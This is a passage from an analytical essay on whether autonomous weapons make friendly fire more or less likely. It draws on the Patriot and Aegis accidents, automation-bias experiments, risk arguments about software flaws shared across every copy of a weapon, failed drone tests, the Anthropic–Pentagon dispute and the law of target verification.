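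The crews were badly prepared to compensate. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 had strengthened the Army's faith in it, and the units' culture stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of drills, which gave crews little practice with confusing situations. Crews mastered the routines and took this as proof that they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

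The study convincingly explains how the crews came to trust the software, but it relies on hindsight and two accidents. Other Patriot crews presumably had much the same training and shot down only missiles. The study can't show how often a better-trained crew would have caught the errors in under 10 seconds.

Hawley called the result automation bias. That term may overstate the role of psychology, since the operators were partly doing what the Army had taught them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes the failings of operators from those of their organization. If standing procedures tell soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the organization is at fault, and choosing less gullible operators won't fix the problem.

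To improve the check, the Army added a fire coordination center to the battalion's command post for a test of new Patriot software around 2006. It had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement. The center resembled the combat information center on an Aegis cruiser. Friendly fire still occurred too often in the test, as did the faults that lead to it, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks. The test was not a fair trial of the new center, because the crews had not reached the required performance in training. But the Gettysburg had a full combat information center in 2024 and its crew still shot down a friendly jet, so adding people may not help if their screens show the wrong information.

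### Experiments with unreliable advice

Many things go wrong at once in an accident, so it is hard to isolate the influence of the machine's advice. Experiments can isolate it, but usually with participants who are not soldiers.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 trials, eight gray images flashed past for about two-thirds of a second each, four with an enemy symbol and four with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

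| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had warned participants that it could be wrong, but they never learned whether their answers were correct, so they had no easy way to discover that its advice was worthless. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people deferred to a talking humanoid 68 percent of the time and to a machine that displayed its answer in a text box 65 percent of the time.

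Participants who had first answered "ally" were less likely to change their minds than those who had first answered "enemy". This is mildly reassuring for friendly fire, because it means people were somewhat easier to persuade not to shoot than to shoot.

The experiment was in effect a memory test. Once the symbol had gone, participants had nothing more to examine, so deferring to a better-informed partner would have been sensible. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9, but they were wrong to assume the robot was better without evidence. The setup is a fair model of an operator who has only the software's output to go on, but not of one who can consult a second radar.

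In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to air defense. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden. They then usually received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

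People changed their first answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so if people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46 percent of those rounds. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those who knew a little, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

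These participants' judgment may have been poor to begin with. In the practice rounds, without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 correct out of 5, barely better than chance.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, and the civilians got 52 percent. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 percent, counting trials where the advice was correct. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

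Even those figures appear to include cases in which the wrong advice matched the person's own wrong answer. If both groups were as accurate as they were in practice, cadets gave up a right answer after wrong advice about 11 percent of the time, and civilians about 35 percent. These rough estimates suggest that people who can do the task themselves are considerably harder to mislead.

The study also concluded that both groups distrusted the AI far more often than they overtrusted it, because they rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis, described as covering cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, seems to have included nearly every easier trial with AI advice. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, 44 percent of them with AI advice, which makes about 520 trials, and the paper reports 516. If half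 the advice was correct, the 229 reported rejections would mean that cadets refused almost nine out of ten correct suggestions. More likely, most of those cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

Better evidence of distrust comes from serving soldiers. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting program and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the program, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and warns that this is a single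 study with clear limitations.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) measured participants' willingness to approve a strike, not their ability to notice a wrong target. Someone can trust a program less than an officer and still accept most of its mistakes. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. A passage from the paper, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's blog, mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from a program called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such hasty reviews were probably wrong, and that the targets instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the important decision before operators reviewed any targets.

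The information people had helps explain the difference between the two kinds of result. Holbrook's participants had none of their own and deferred heavily, while the cadets could see the wings and tail and mostly kept to their answers. Workload probably also affects how much people defer. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, found that aviators complied with automation more when their workload was higher, and that their stated trust in it was not enough to predict how they used it.

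Participants in all of these experiments were asked for a decision. None of the experiments tested whether a person watching a screen would step in unprompted, so the results are more relevant to systems in which a person must approve each shot than to those in which a person can veto one.

### People without a machine's advice

A human check can also fail when the person isn't relying on software. CNA counted 109 American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which friendly fire caused 19, or 17 percent. The Patriot accidents presumably account for only one of the 19, the Navy pilot, since the other two people they killed were British. CNA found that these friendly fire attacks often happened because people misidentified friendly forces or lost track of where they were.

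Some of those people did check. Near Basra, the pilots of two American A-10 attack aircraft saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panel that marks friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who wrongly told them they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots decided that the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find, and attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

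Much the same happened at Nasiriyah, where a Marine company under heavy fire called for air support without knowing that another company had already crossed the bridge. The pilots heard that no friendly forces were north of the bridge. They made at least eight attacks, and American fire killed at least 10 Marines. When the survivors tried to retreat across the bridge, the company that had called for air support told the pilots not to let them back.

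In 2009, Ramos's platoon of Rangers fired at the wrong place 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, after climbing from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another. Exhaustion probably contributed, but the agreement between the reports may have done more harm, because it gave Ramos little reason to ask whether the people moving on the ridge were Americans.

People also overrule machines that are right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. If they had trusted automation as much as the Patriot crews did, everyone on board the airliner might have survived.

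These cases can't show whether people or software make more mistakes, because nobody counted how often either identified a target correctly. But they make it hard to treat a person's approval as proof of a target's identity.

### What seems to help

The best field evidence supports making fewer decisions in the last few seconds. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. From 2009, the NATO-led force there changed how it planned operations. It studied normal daily life in an area so that troops would be less likely to mistake it for a threat, and placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs. The force caused fewer civilian casualties, with no apparent loss of effectiveness and no rise in its own casualties.

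This comparison concerned civilians rather than friendly troops, and the war changed over the period it covered. But the same approach should help with friendly fire. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), a Virginia Tech study, describes misidentification as the last link in a chain that can include failures of navigation and communication. On the Gettysburg, a correct list of the jets still in the air might have helped more than another minute at the radar screen.

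Telling people how far they can trust a device also seems to help. A researcher told Motherboard that soldiers detected targets much better with an automatic aid than without one, even when the aid was biased. According to the article, they shot better especially when they knew how much to trust it.

Many combat identification devices query a transponder worn by friendly soldiers. As with aircraft, a missing reply doesn't prove that the target is an enemy. A soldier who has heard that such a device is "90 percent reliable" may still assume that anyone who doesn't reply is almost certainly an enemy. But if a patrol meets 50 friendly soldiers and 10 enemies, and one friendly transponder in ten is broken, five friends and ten enemies won't reply, so a third of those who don't reply will be friends. The soldier needs to know this proportion, not just how reliable the device is.

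Training probably helps too, but the West Point comparison can't prove it, because the cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways and took the test three years later. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. These descriptions had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy in the experiment, though in real life it would be sensible to give more weight to a better-tested adviser. A crew that hears only good things about its weapon is in a similar position to the cadets.

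Explanations on the screen are a less certain remedy. They closed the gap in trust in the Israeli study, but an explanation does harm when it makes a wrong recommendation more persuasive. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that the most effective designs get people to verify the machine's answer independently, and that simplistic explanations can increase misplaced trust. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is not enough by itself. Holbrook's participants did that, and most still deferred to the machine, whose answer they could not check without another look at the symbol.

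An uncrewed weapon may allow time for a second look. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report on the 2003 accidents that Brookings quotes, argues that a drone can hold fire and move closer to see whether a threat is real, because only the drone would be lost if it was. A Patriot crew can't take that risk as lightly when the missile on their screen appears to be heading for them.

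## Do autonomous weapons make friendly fire more or less likely?

Whether autonomous weapons will cause more friendly fire than people do depends on how often they make mistakes and how much damage each mistake does. Software could well make fewer mistakes than people but do more damage with each one. There are no good public figures for either the error rate or the damage, so the debate relies on a few accidents, some failed tests and a lot of reasoning.

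### The same flaw in every copy

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, granted that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one a person controls, but worried about what happens when it does fail. A person who has to approve each shot can stop a faulty weapon after the first bad one, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type run the same software, so they may all fail in the same way at about the same time. Scharre called the worst case "mass fratricide". Different people in the same situation tend to make different mistakes, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make an identical one at once.

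Suppose an army has 1,000 guns, and each one encounters one friendly vehicle a day. A human crew has a 1 percent chance of firing at the vehicle, independently of the other crews. Software almost never fires at it, but on one day in 1,000 some unusual condition, such as a new kind of jamming, makes every copy fire.

| Friendly vehicles fired on | 1,000 human crews | 1,000 copies of one program |
|---|---|---|
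| Typical day | About 10 | 0 |
| Average per day | 10 | 1 |
| Worst day in 1,000 | About 20 | 1,000 |

On average the software is ten times safer, and it would have a 90 percent chance of getting through a 100-day trial without an accident. But in a war that lasted a year, there would be about a 31 percent chance of at least one day when the guns fired on all 1,000 vehicles. An army might reasonably prefer to lose ten vehicles a day, which it can plan for, even though its expected losses over the year would be ten times as high.

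The number of accidents on the worst day depends on how soon someone can intervene. If the friendly vehicles arrived over several hours and commanders could switch off every gun after the first 30 accidents, the software's worst day would be only slightly worse than the crews'. If nobody could switch off the guns, and each fired at four friendly vehicles before running out of ammunition, there could be 4,000 accidents.

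Scharre compared weapons that attack enemy radars to show how much the risk of friendly fire depends on a weapon's design. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for over two and a half hours. If both had a fault that made friendly radars look hostile, the Harpy would have more than 30 times as long to find one. The Harpy could still destroy only one radar, but a reusable drone with several missiles could destroy several.

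There is no known case of mass friendly fire by autonomous weapons, but identical machines have failed together. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the line's effect on the software. Scharre also cited estimates that rigorous testing can reduce programming errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so at those rates it would contain at least 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most are presumably harmless, but nobody can test every combination of conditions that might make one dangerous.

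Scharre's account of the second Patriot accident in 2003 is an example of an unforeseen combination of events. In other accounts, the software classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but in Scharre's, Patriot was tracking a missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the system to "ready" without realizing that this would make it fire, and the interceptor may then have locked on to a jet that happened to be nearby. If so, neither better aircraft recognition nor a friendly-kill penalty would have prevented the launch, because the system fired without having to classify the jet as friendly or hostile.

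The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people err independently. The Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system, and other Aegis ships had the same IFF fault as the Gettysburg. If 1,000 crews accept whatever their screens show, they will fail together much as 1,000 copies of a program would. Scharre also gave less weight to how much easier shared software is to fix. Once engineers find a flaw, one update can correct every copy, while an army has to retrain its crews one by one.

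### CNA's more relaxed view

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report for the research organization CNA, Lewis (2018) concluded that the problems people commonly raise about military AI carry a low risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire. People worried, for example, that AI would destroy the world, that nobody would be accountable for what autonomous weapons did, and that the weapons could not tell legitimate targets from others. Lewis thought that some of these concerns were about capabilities the technology did not yet have, and that others did not take into account the longer process in which militaries use a weapon, where people also gather intelligence, plan the operation and set limits.

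Lewis thought the public debate focused on the wrong dangers, not that autonomous weapons were safe. Lewis compared the debate to the oil company BP, whose chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking, three years before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. Lewis also thought militaries tend to concentrate on developing a capability and neglect what they need to use it safely. The technological part of the argument is now dated. In 2018 a drone that chose its own target in a city was largely a hypothetical worry, but Ukrainian investigators believe that one killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in 2026.

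In an earlier report that year, CNA argued that a person's final decision to fire is a weaker safeguard than people assume, and that militaries should build protection into the whole targeting process. The evidence from Afghanistan supports this argument fairly well. CNA also warned against treating obedience to rules as proof of safety. It cited an early study in which self-driving cars were five times more likely to crash than conventional cars, though they were never at fault. The cars followed the rules of the road but did not anticipate human drivers who broke them. An autonomous weapon could likewise fail to anticipate mistakes by friendly troops. If it fires only into an area that everyone has orders to avoid, it can hit a platoon that got lost there without breaking its rules.

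Scharre and CNA disagree less than they seem to. Scharre accepted that a person often won't prevent the first mistake, and valued the person mainly for stopping the weapons from repeating it. CNA's earlier safeguards, such as careful planning and limits on where a weapon operates, would also reduce the damage from a shared flaw. But these safeguards have to be in place beforehand, and planners may not have set the right limits for a flaw that nobody foresaw, so someone still has to be able to turn the weapons off.

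### Machines without fear

Arkin (2015), who designed the ethical governor, argued that robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do. Robots don't get angry or frustrated, and they could combine information from more sources than a person can. They also don't have to protect themselves, so they can hold fire when unsure of a target. Arkin wanted them to follow the rule "First do no harm" rather than shoot first.

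Failing to shoot an enemy can be fatal for a tank crew, but an expendable robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait and look again before firing. In the firing rule, with a penalty of 99 for killing a friend, reducing the penalty for failing to shoot an enemy from 10 to 0 lowers the acceptable chance of hitting a friend from 10 percent to 1 percent.

This is less useful if the robot is guarding people, because an enemy that gets past it can still kill them. A Patriot battery or a warship isn't expendable either, whether or not a person fires its missiles. A robot that always lets the other side shoot first will often be destroyed, so its owners may be tempted to make it fire sooner.

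Removing anger would probably do more to prevent atrocities than to prevent friendly fire. Coordination problems, misidentification and inexperience accounted for 90 percent of the US Army's direct-fire cases. Fear must have contributed to some of these, but a machine that feels no fear can also lack information about where its own side is.

Arkin also expected machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human habit of interpreting new information to fit what one already expects. This habit contributed to the Vincennes disaster and probably to the American air attack near Basra. But software has a similar weakness if most contacts in its training games were hostile, because it learns to treat new contacts as likely to be hostile.

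### Where autonomy might be safe

Arkin would have limited autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarized zone. They would work alongside soldiers and be used in major wars between states rather than in counterinsurgencies, where they would meet more civilians. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places, such as the open ocean, high altitudes and structured airspace, but rejects them in close ground combat, including clearing rooms, which Arkin would have allowed.

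Ramos argues that ground combat requires judgment about intentions and context, which AI "structurally cannot replace". Software compares images with patterns it has learned, while a soldier asks what a person on the street is trying to do. Ramos thinks that some of these gaps are not data problems, whereas former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others have treated them as temporary problems that more data and computing power can solve.

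The 2009 accident is weak evidence for this argument. It shows that the task is hard even for an experienced officer, but not that software would have done worse. Ramos wants the machine to inform the decision and a person to make it, which seems sensible for now. The claim that software could never make the decision well goes much further, and predictions of that kind have often turned out to be wrong.

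Arkin's and Ramos's lists of missions need changing to account for friendly fire, because Arkin and Ramos were thinking largely about civilians. A robot clearing rooms in a major war may meet few civilians, but its own side's soldiers may be behind the next door. The perimeter of a demilitarized zone is a better choice, since friendly troops rarely approach from the enemy's side. CNA's suggestion of starting with easier settings has the same problem. It lists air defense among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify, but the Patriot and Gettysburg accidents happened during air defense.

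The open ocean is the strongest item on Ramos's list, because warships are few, large and slow, and a navy usually knows where its own are. This may change as navies buy small autonomous boats, since a weapon that attacks any unknown small boat would encounter many more friendly ones. Reuters' *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025) reported that one American company was already making dozens of autonomous boats a month.

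### Would an army field a weapon that endangers its own troops?

Some people expect the problem to largely correct itself, because no army wants a weapon that kills its own soldiers. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its directive on autonomous weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries." On this view, an unsafe weapon is one that doesn't work well. Horowitz was not very worried about an unreliable American drone swarm, but he acknowledged that other militaries may be a concern.

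The argument should be stronger for friendly fire than for civilian deaths, because the victims are on the army's own side. Some history also supports it. IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* reports that the US military resisted autonomous weapons for many years, partly because it feared friendly-fire accidents. After the Patriot accidents in 2003, the Army restricted the system's automatic mode.

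But wanting a reliable weapon doesn't guarantee that anyone will repair it. Training exercises had repeatedly revealed Patriot's IFF problem before 2003, and the Gettysburg's IFF system had been failing for weeks. Pilots were most at risk from these faults, but they don't control the budgets for air-defense radars. Two of the three people killed in the Patriot accidents were from a different country than the battery's crew.

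An army also has a self-interested reason to accept some avoidable friendly fire, because it wants to win and to lose as few soldiers as it can overall. Suppose it expects to lose 200 soldiers a month on some stretch of the front. With a hastily built autonomous drone, it would lose 120 to the enemy and 20 to the drone. Fielding the drone would save 60 lives a month, so a commander who cares only about the army's own soldiers should field it, even though friendly fire will rise. If the army instead waited a month for a version that kills only 5 of its soldiers a month, it would lose 60 more soldiers during the wait and 15 fewer in each later month. Waiting would therefore save lives overall only if the war lasted more than four months after that.

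Cheap drones make it more tempting to skip testing. A $5 million test program adds little to the price of a warship, but spread over 10,000 drones it adds $500 to each, which could double the price of a simple one. Cheap drones also mean more weapons in the air. If a new design halves the risk of friendly fire per flight but the army flies three times as many, friendly fire incidents will increase by half.

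The self-interest argument also assumes that an army can tell whether its weapon is safe. In the example of the 1,000 guns, an honest and careful army would probably have seen no accidents in a 100-day trial. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points out that if developers repeatedly adjust a system for one narrow setting, it may fit their tests well and perform worse elsewhere. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) warns that even rigorously tested systems may behave unpredictably in real conditions. A military can avoid some of these problems by testing in places that the developers have never seen, but in peacetime it can't fully imitate an enemy.

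A well-funded military in peacetime is unlikely to knowingly field a weapon that often attacks its own side, because doing so would hurt its own interests. Self-interest offers much less protection when faults are rare, when fixing them is someone else's job, or when the country is fighting for survival.

### Failed tests in 2025

Press reports from 2025 describe failures in American autonomous systems. Several of these failures put friendly personnel in danger, but none involved a weapon that mistook a friend for an enemy.

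Reuters obtained videos of a Navy test off California in July 2025 in which one autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed in the water. Weeks earlier, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. The captain was thrown into the water but declined medical attention. A person with direct knowledge of both accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external software. The Pentagon then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with one of the software companies.

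The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported that more than a dozen drone boats using software from Anduril, a large defense startup, failed during a Navy exercise in May 2025, and that sailors warned of a possible threat to life. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the boats automatically went idle because they had not followed their instructions. Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of the company's Altius drones crashed in tests in November 2025, one after a dive of 8,000 feet. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reported that another Anduril drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during training in Germany in January 2025. Anduril objected to what it called a wave of critical coverage.

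These reports are weak evidence about how often autonomous systems fail, because journalists report crashes and seldom count the hours without incident. They do show that some of these systems still had trouble with steering and communication in 2025, which come before any decision about whom to shoot. A boat that can't reliably follow instructions may also fail to respond to a cease-fire order.

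Stopping isn't always safe either. It is a reasonable response when a boat loses track of its orders, but the boat that was hit in July had also stopped. In battle, an idle boat could block a friendly ship or leave a gap in its defenses.

The reports offer some support for the self-interest argument, since most of these failures happened in tests or exercises and the Pentagon paused a contract. DroneXL, a trade publication, reported that technical failures had also put the Replicator program far behind its schedule for quickly fielding thousands of drones. We would expect such delays if a military won't accept drones that don't work. But the Pentagon rushed to launch the program because it feared a war over Taiwan, and in an actual war it might accept the same faulty drones.

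### Anthropic's refusal

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models, which were already running on the Pentagon's classified networks, in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general-purpose models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." Amodei accepted that such weapons may one day prove critical for national defense. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. A day later, Anthropic said in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that using current models this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians.

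The Pentagon wanted AI companies to agree to any lawful use of their models. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company sued. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026, but a month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that 17 former national security officials asked the full court in October to rehear the case.

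Anthropic worried about weapons firing when they shouldn't, while the judges worried about systems stopping when they are needed. Either failure can kill soldiers. But the ruling was about whether the Pentagon could reasonably treat the company as a risk, so it isn't evidence that the models are reliable enough for weapons.

Anthropic's refusal is moderately good evidence that they were not. The company knows its own models well, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a cheaper way. But the two statements included no error rates or descriptions of tests with weapons, so outsiders can't check the judgment or tell how quickly it might change. Anthropic repeated the judgment in September 2026.

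Amodei's claim was also only about frontier models, which are very different from the small image classifiers in a drone or the rules in Patriot's software. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic is right about large language models, but that the Pentagon wasn't trying to put them in autonomous weapons. A weapon that must work without a data link can't use a model that runs only in a distant data center. If Horowitz is right, Anthropic and the Pentagon were disagreeing about a future use, and may have agreed about reliability.

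### What it would take to find out

Most of these disagreements are about facts. Arkin and Ramos expect different error rates from machines in ground combat, and Scharre expects errors to come in clusters. A military could measure both how often the machines make errors and whether those errors cluster.

| Disagreement | Data that would help | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Do people or machines fire on friends more often? | Errors per friendly contact, with the same sensors and in the same conditions | Accident counts, but apparently no matched comparison |
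| Do copies of a weapon fail together? | Errors grouped by day, place and software version | Isolated cases, such as the F-22s |
| Can a person stop a run of errors? | Time and shots between the first error and the halt | A few investigations, such as the Gettysburg's |
| Do armies hold back unsafe weapons? | Faults known before fielding, and how long repairs took | Patriot, Aegis and press reports of tests |

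The first comparison has to test people and machines under the same conditions, because they currently get different tasks. Patriot's automatic mode handles missiles that arrive too fast for a person, while people handle many of the confusing cases. Machines might have fewer accidents per engagement only because they had easier targets. A fairer test would run the software in the background beside human crews in exercises, record what each would have done, and later establish what every contact was. It would also have to count missed enemies, because a system can avoid friendly fire by not firing at all.

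Such a test would have to be large. If crews fire on 1 percent of friendly contacts and software fires on 0.5 percent, the test would need about 4,700 friendly contacts for crews and another 4,700 for software to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Clustered errors make this much harder. In the example of the 1,000 guns, three days of testing would produce 3,000 contacts but almost certainly miss the dangerous condition, because all the guns share the same conditions each day. To be 95 percent confident of seeing that condition at least once, the army would have to test on about 3,000 different days.

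A low error rate can also mislead. Defense One (2015) wrote that an autonomous weapon might work perfectly 99.99 percent of the time and still fail badly in the rest. Patriot's two accidents in 2003 were rare compared with the number of coalition flights but common compared with the number of times it fired. Anyone who publishes an error rate therefore needs to specify the denominator, such as flights or firings.

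Almost none of this information is public. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, found that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software in attack drones can do and whether anyone has used it in combat without human oversight. They called for detailed public reports on such weapons' capabilities, deployments and results. CNA had already urged governments to compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong target. Militaries have a reason for secrecy, because figures showing when a weapon makes mistakes would help an enemy cause them.

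Even perfect data wouldn't settle some of the disagreement. Ramos told a commander right after the 2009 accident that the decision and the responsibility were his, and some people will want a person to be able to say that however accurate the machines become. Others will side with Horowitz, who finds the ethical objections unpersuasive if a weapon hits its intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a person is still accountable for using it. People would also still have to decide whether an army should accept a small chance of losing 1,000 vehicles in one day in order to lose fewer over the whole war.

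## What do law and military rules require?

The law of armed conflict treats mistaken strikes on civilians differently from friendly fire. If an autonomous weapon destroys a bus that its software misidentified as a troop carrier, the attacking state may have broken a treaty. If the weapon destroys one of the state's own troop carriers, the state has probably broken no international rule, and the consequences depend mostly on its own military discipline and courts.

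### Civilians and one's own troops

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, contains the main rules on attacks. It requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to attack only military objectives. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The United States never ratified the protocol, but *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that the duty to verify is also part of customary law, which binds states that have not ratified it.

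The protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", and a state's own soldiers are not its adversary. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which tried war crimes from that country's civil war, held in 2009 that the law of armed conflict does not protect fighters from violence by their own side. The court considered such violence mainly a matter for national criminal law and human rights law.

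Some laws of war do protect people from their own side. In 2017, appeals judges at the International Criminal Court ruled that soldiers can be victims of the war crimes of rape and sexual slavery even if the perpetrators belong to the same force. The First Geneva Convention requires armies to protect wounded soldiers, including their own. But these rules are mostly about abuse and neglect, and a mistaken shot at a healthy teammate is neither. Drivers, journalists and other civilians who travel with an army remain civilians, so a careless strike on a friendly convoy could still break the rules that protect them.

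The duty to verify protects friendly troops indirectly. Under the protocol, an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and destroying one's own truck offers none. Someone who checks a truck as carefully as the law requires will therefore often discover that it is friendly. The protection is weakest when both armies use the same tank, because an attacker can confirm that the target is not a civilian vehicle without learning which army it belongs to.

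The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, but it does not require those precautions to succeed. Attacking civilians is a war crime only if it is intentional. A crew that mistakenly hit a bus after checking everything it could may therefore have broken no law.

National law varies more. In April 2002 an American F-16 pilot bombed Canadian soldiers who were holding a night firing exercise near Kandahar, killing four. The US Air Force charged the pilot with manslaughter but dropped that charge, and in 2004 it reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700 for dereliction of duty. American soldiers generally can't sue their government over injuries in service. In their 1951 agreement on the status of forces, NATO members waived claims against one another for service members killed or injured on duty.

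British courts have been more open to such claims. In Iraq in 2003, a British tank crew fired on another British tank and killed two of its crew. A widow and two survivors sued the defense ministry, arguing that it should have provided better identification equipment and training. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed the negligence claims to proceed, without deciding whether the ministry had been negligent. The case suggests that a government could be liable for sending troops to war without adequate protection against friendly fire.

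### When does anyone verify the target?

A person who picks a specific target and sends a missile to it has to verify the target before launch. The timing is less obvious if the person only describes a type of target and leaves the weapon to find one. According to Sari, a law professor at the University of Exeter, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggests that the operator must still complete the verification before launch. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty applies to the actual person or object that the weapon attacks, and nobody knows which one that will be until the weapon finds it.

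Sari divides the duty into four parts: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and settling on one particular person or object (individuation). Suppose an army sends a drone across a river to find enemy supply trucks. The work might divide as follows.

| Part of the duty | Before launch | After the drone finds a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Staff study which trucks the enemy uses and where | The camera records this truck |
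| Judging reliability | Staff assess their sources and the software's test results | The software estimates how sure it is of this image |
| Deciding whether the target is lawful | A lawyer advises that the enemy's supply trucks are military objectives | The truck may turn out to be carrying refugees |
| Individuation | Impossible, because nobody has found a truck yet | The drone settles on this truck |

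Friendly fire would occur in the last column. The lawyer's advice was about enemy trucks, so it doesn't help if the drone selects a friendly truck that took the wrong bridge. Sari also notes that a weapon's sensors and processors are far more limited than the resources of a headquarters. Staff at headquarters may know that a friendly convoy is overdue, while the drone has only an image of a truck.

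The timing of verification also affects the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. An attacker can weigh that harm against the value of a military target only after verifying that the target is military, so if verification is incomplete at launch, the weighing is incomplete too.

Sari's argument about timing seems right, and it creates a problem for the ICRC's position that nobody may delegate a legal assessment to a machine. If no person is watching when the drone finds the truck, only the drone can complete the assessment. A state that accepts the ICRC's position would have to keep a person in contact with the drone, or limit the drone to places and targets where little remains to assess.

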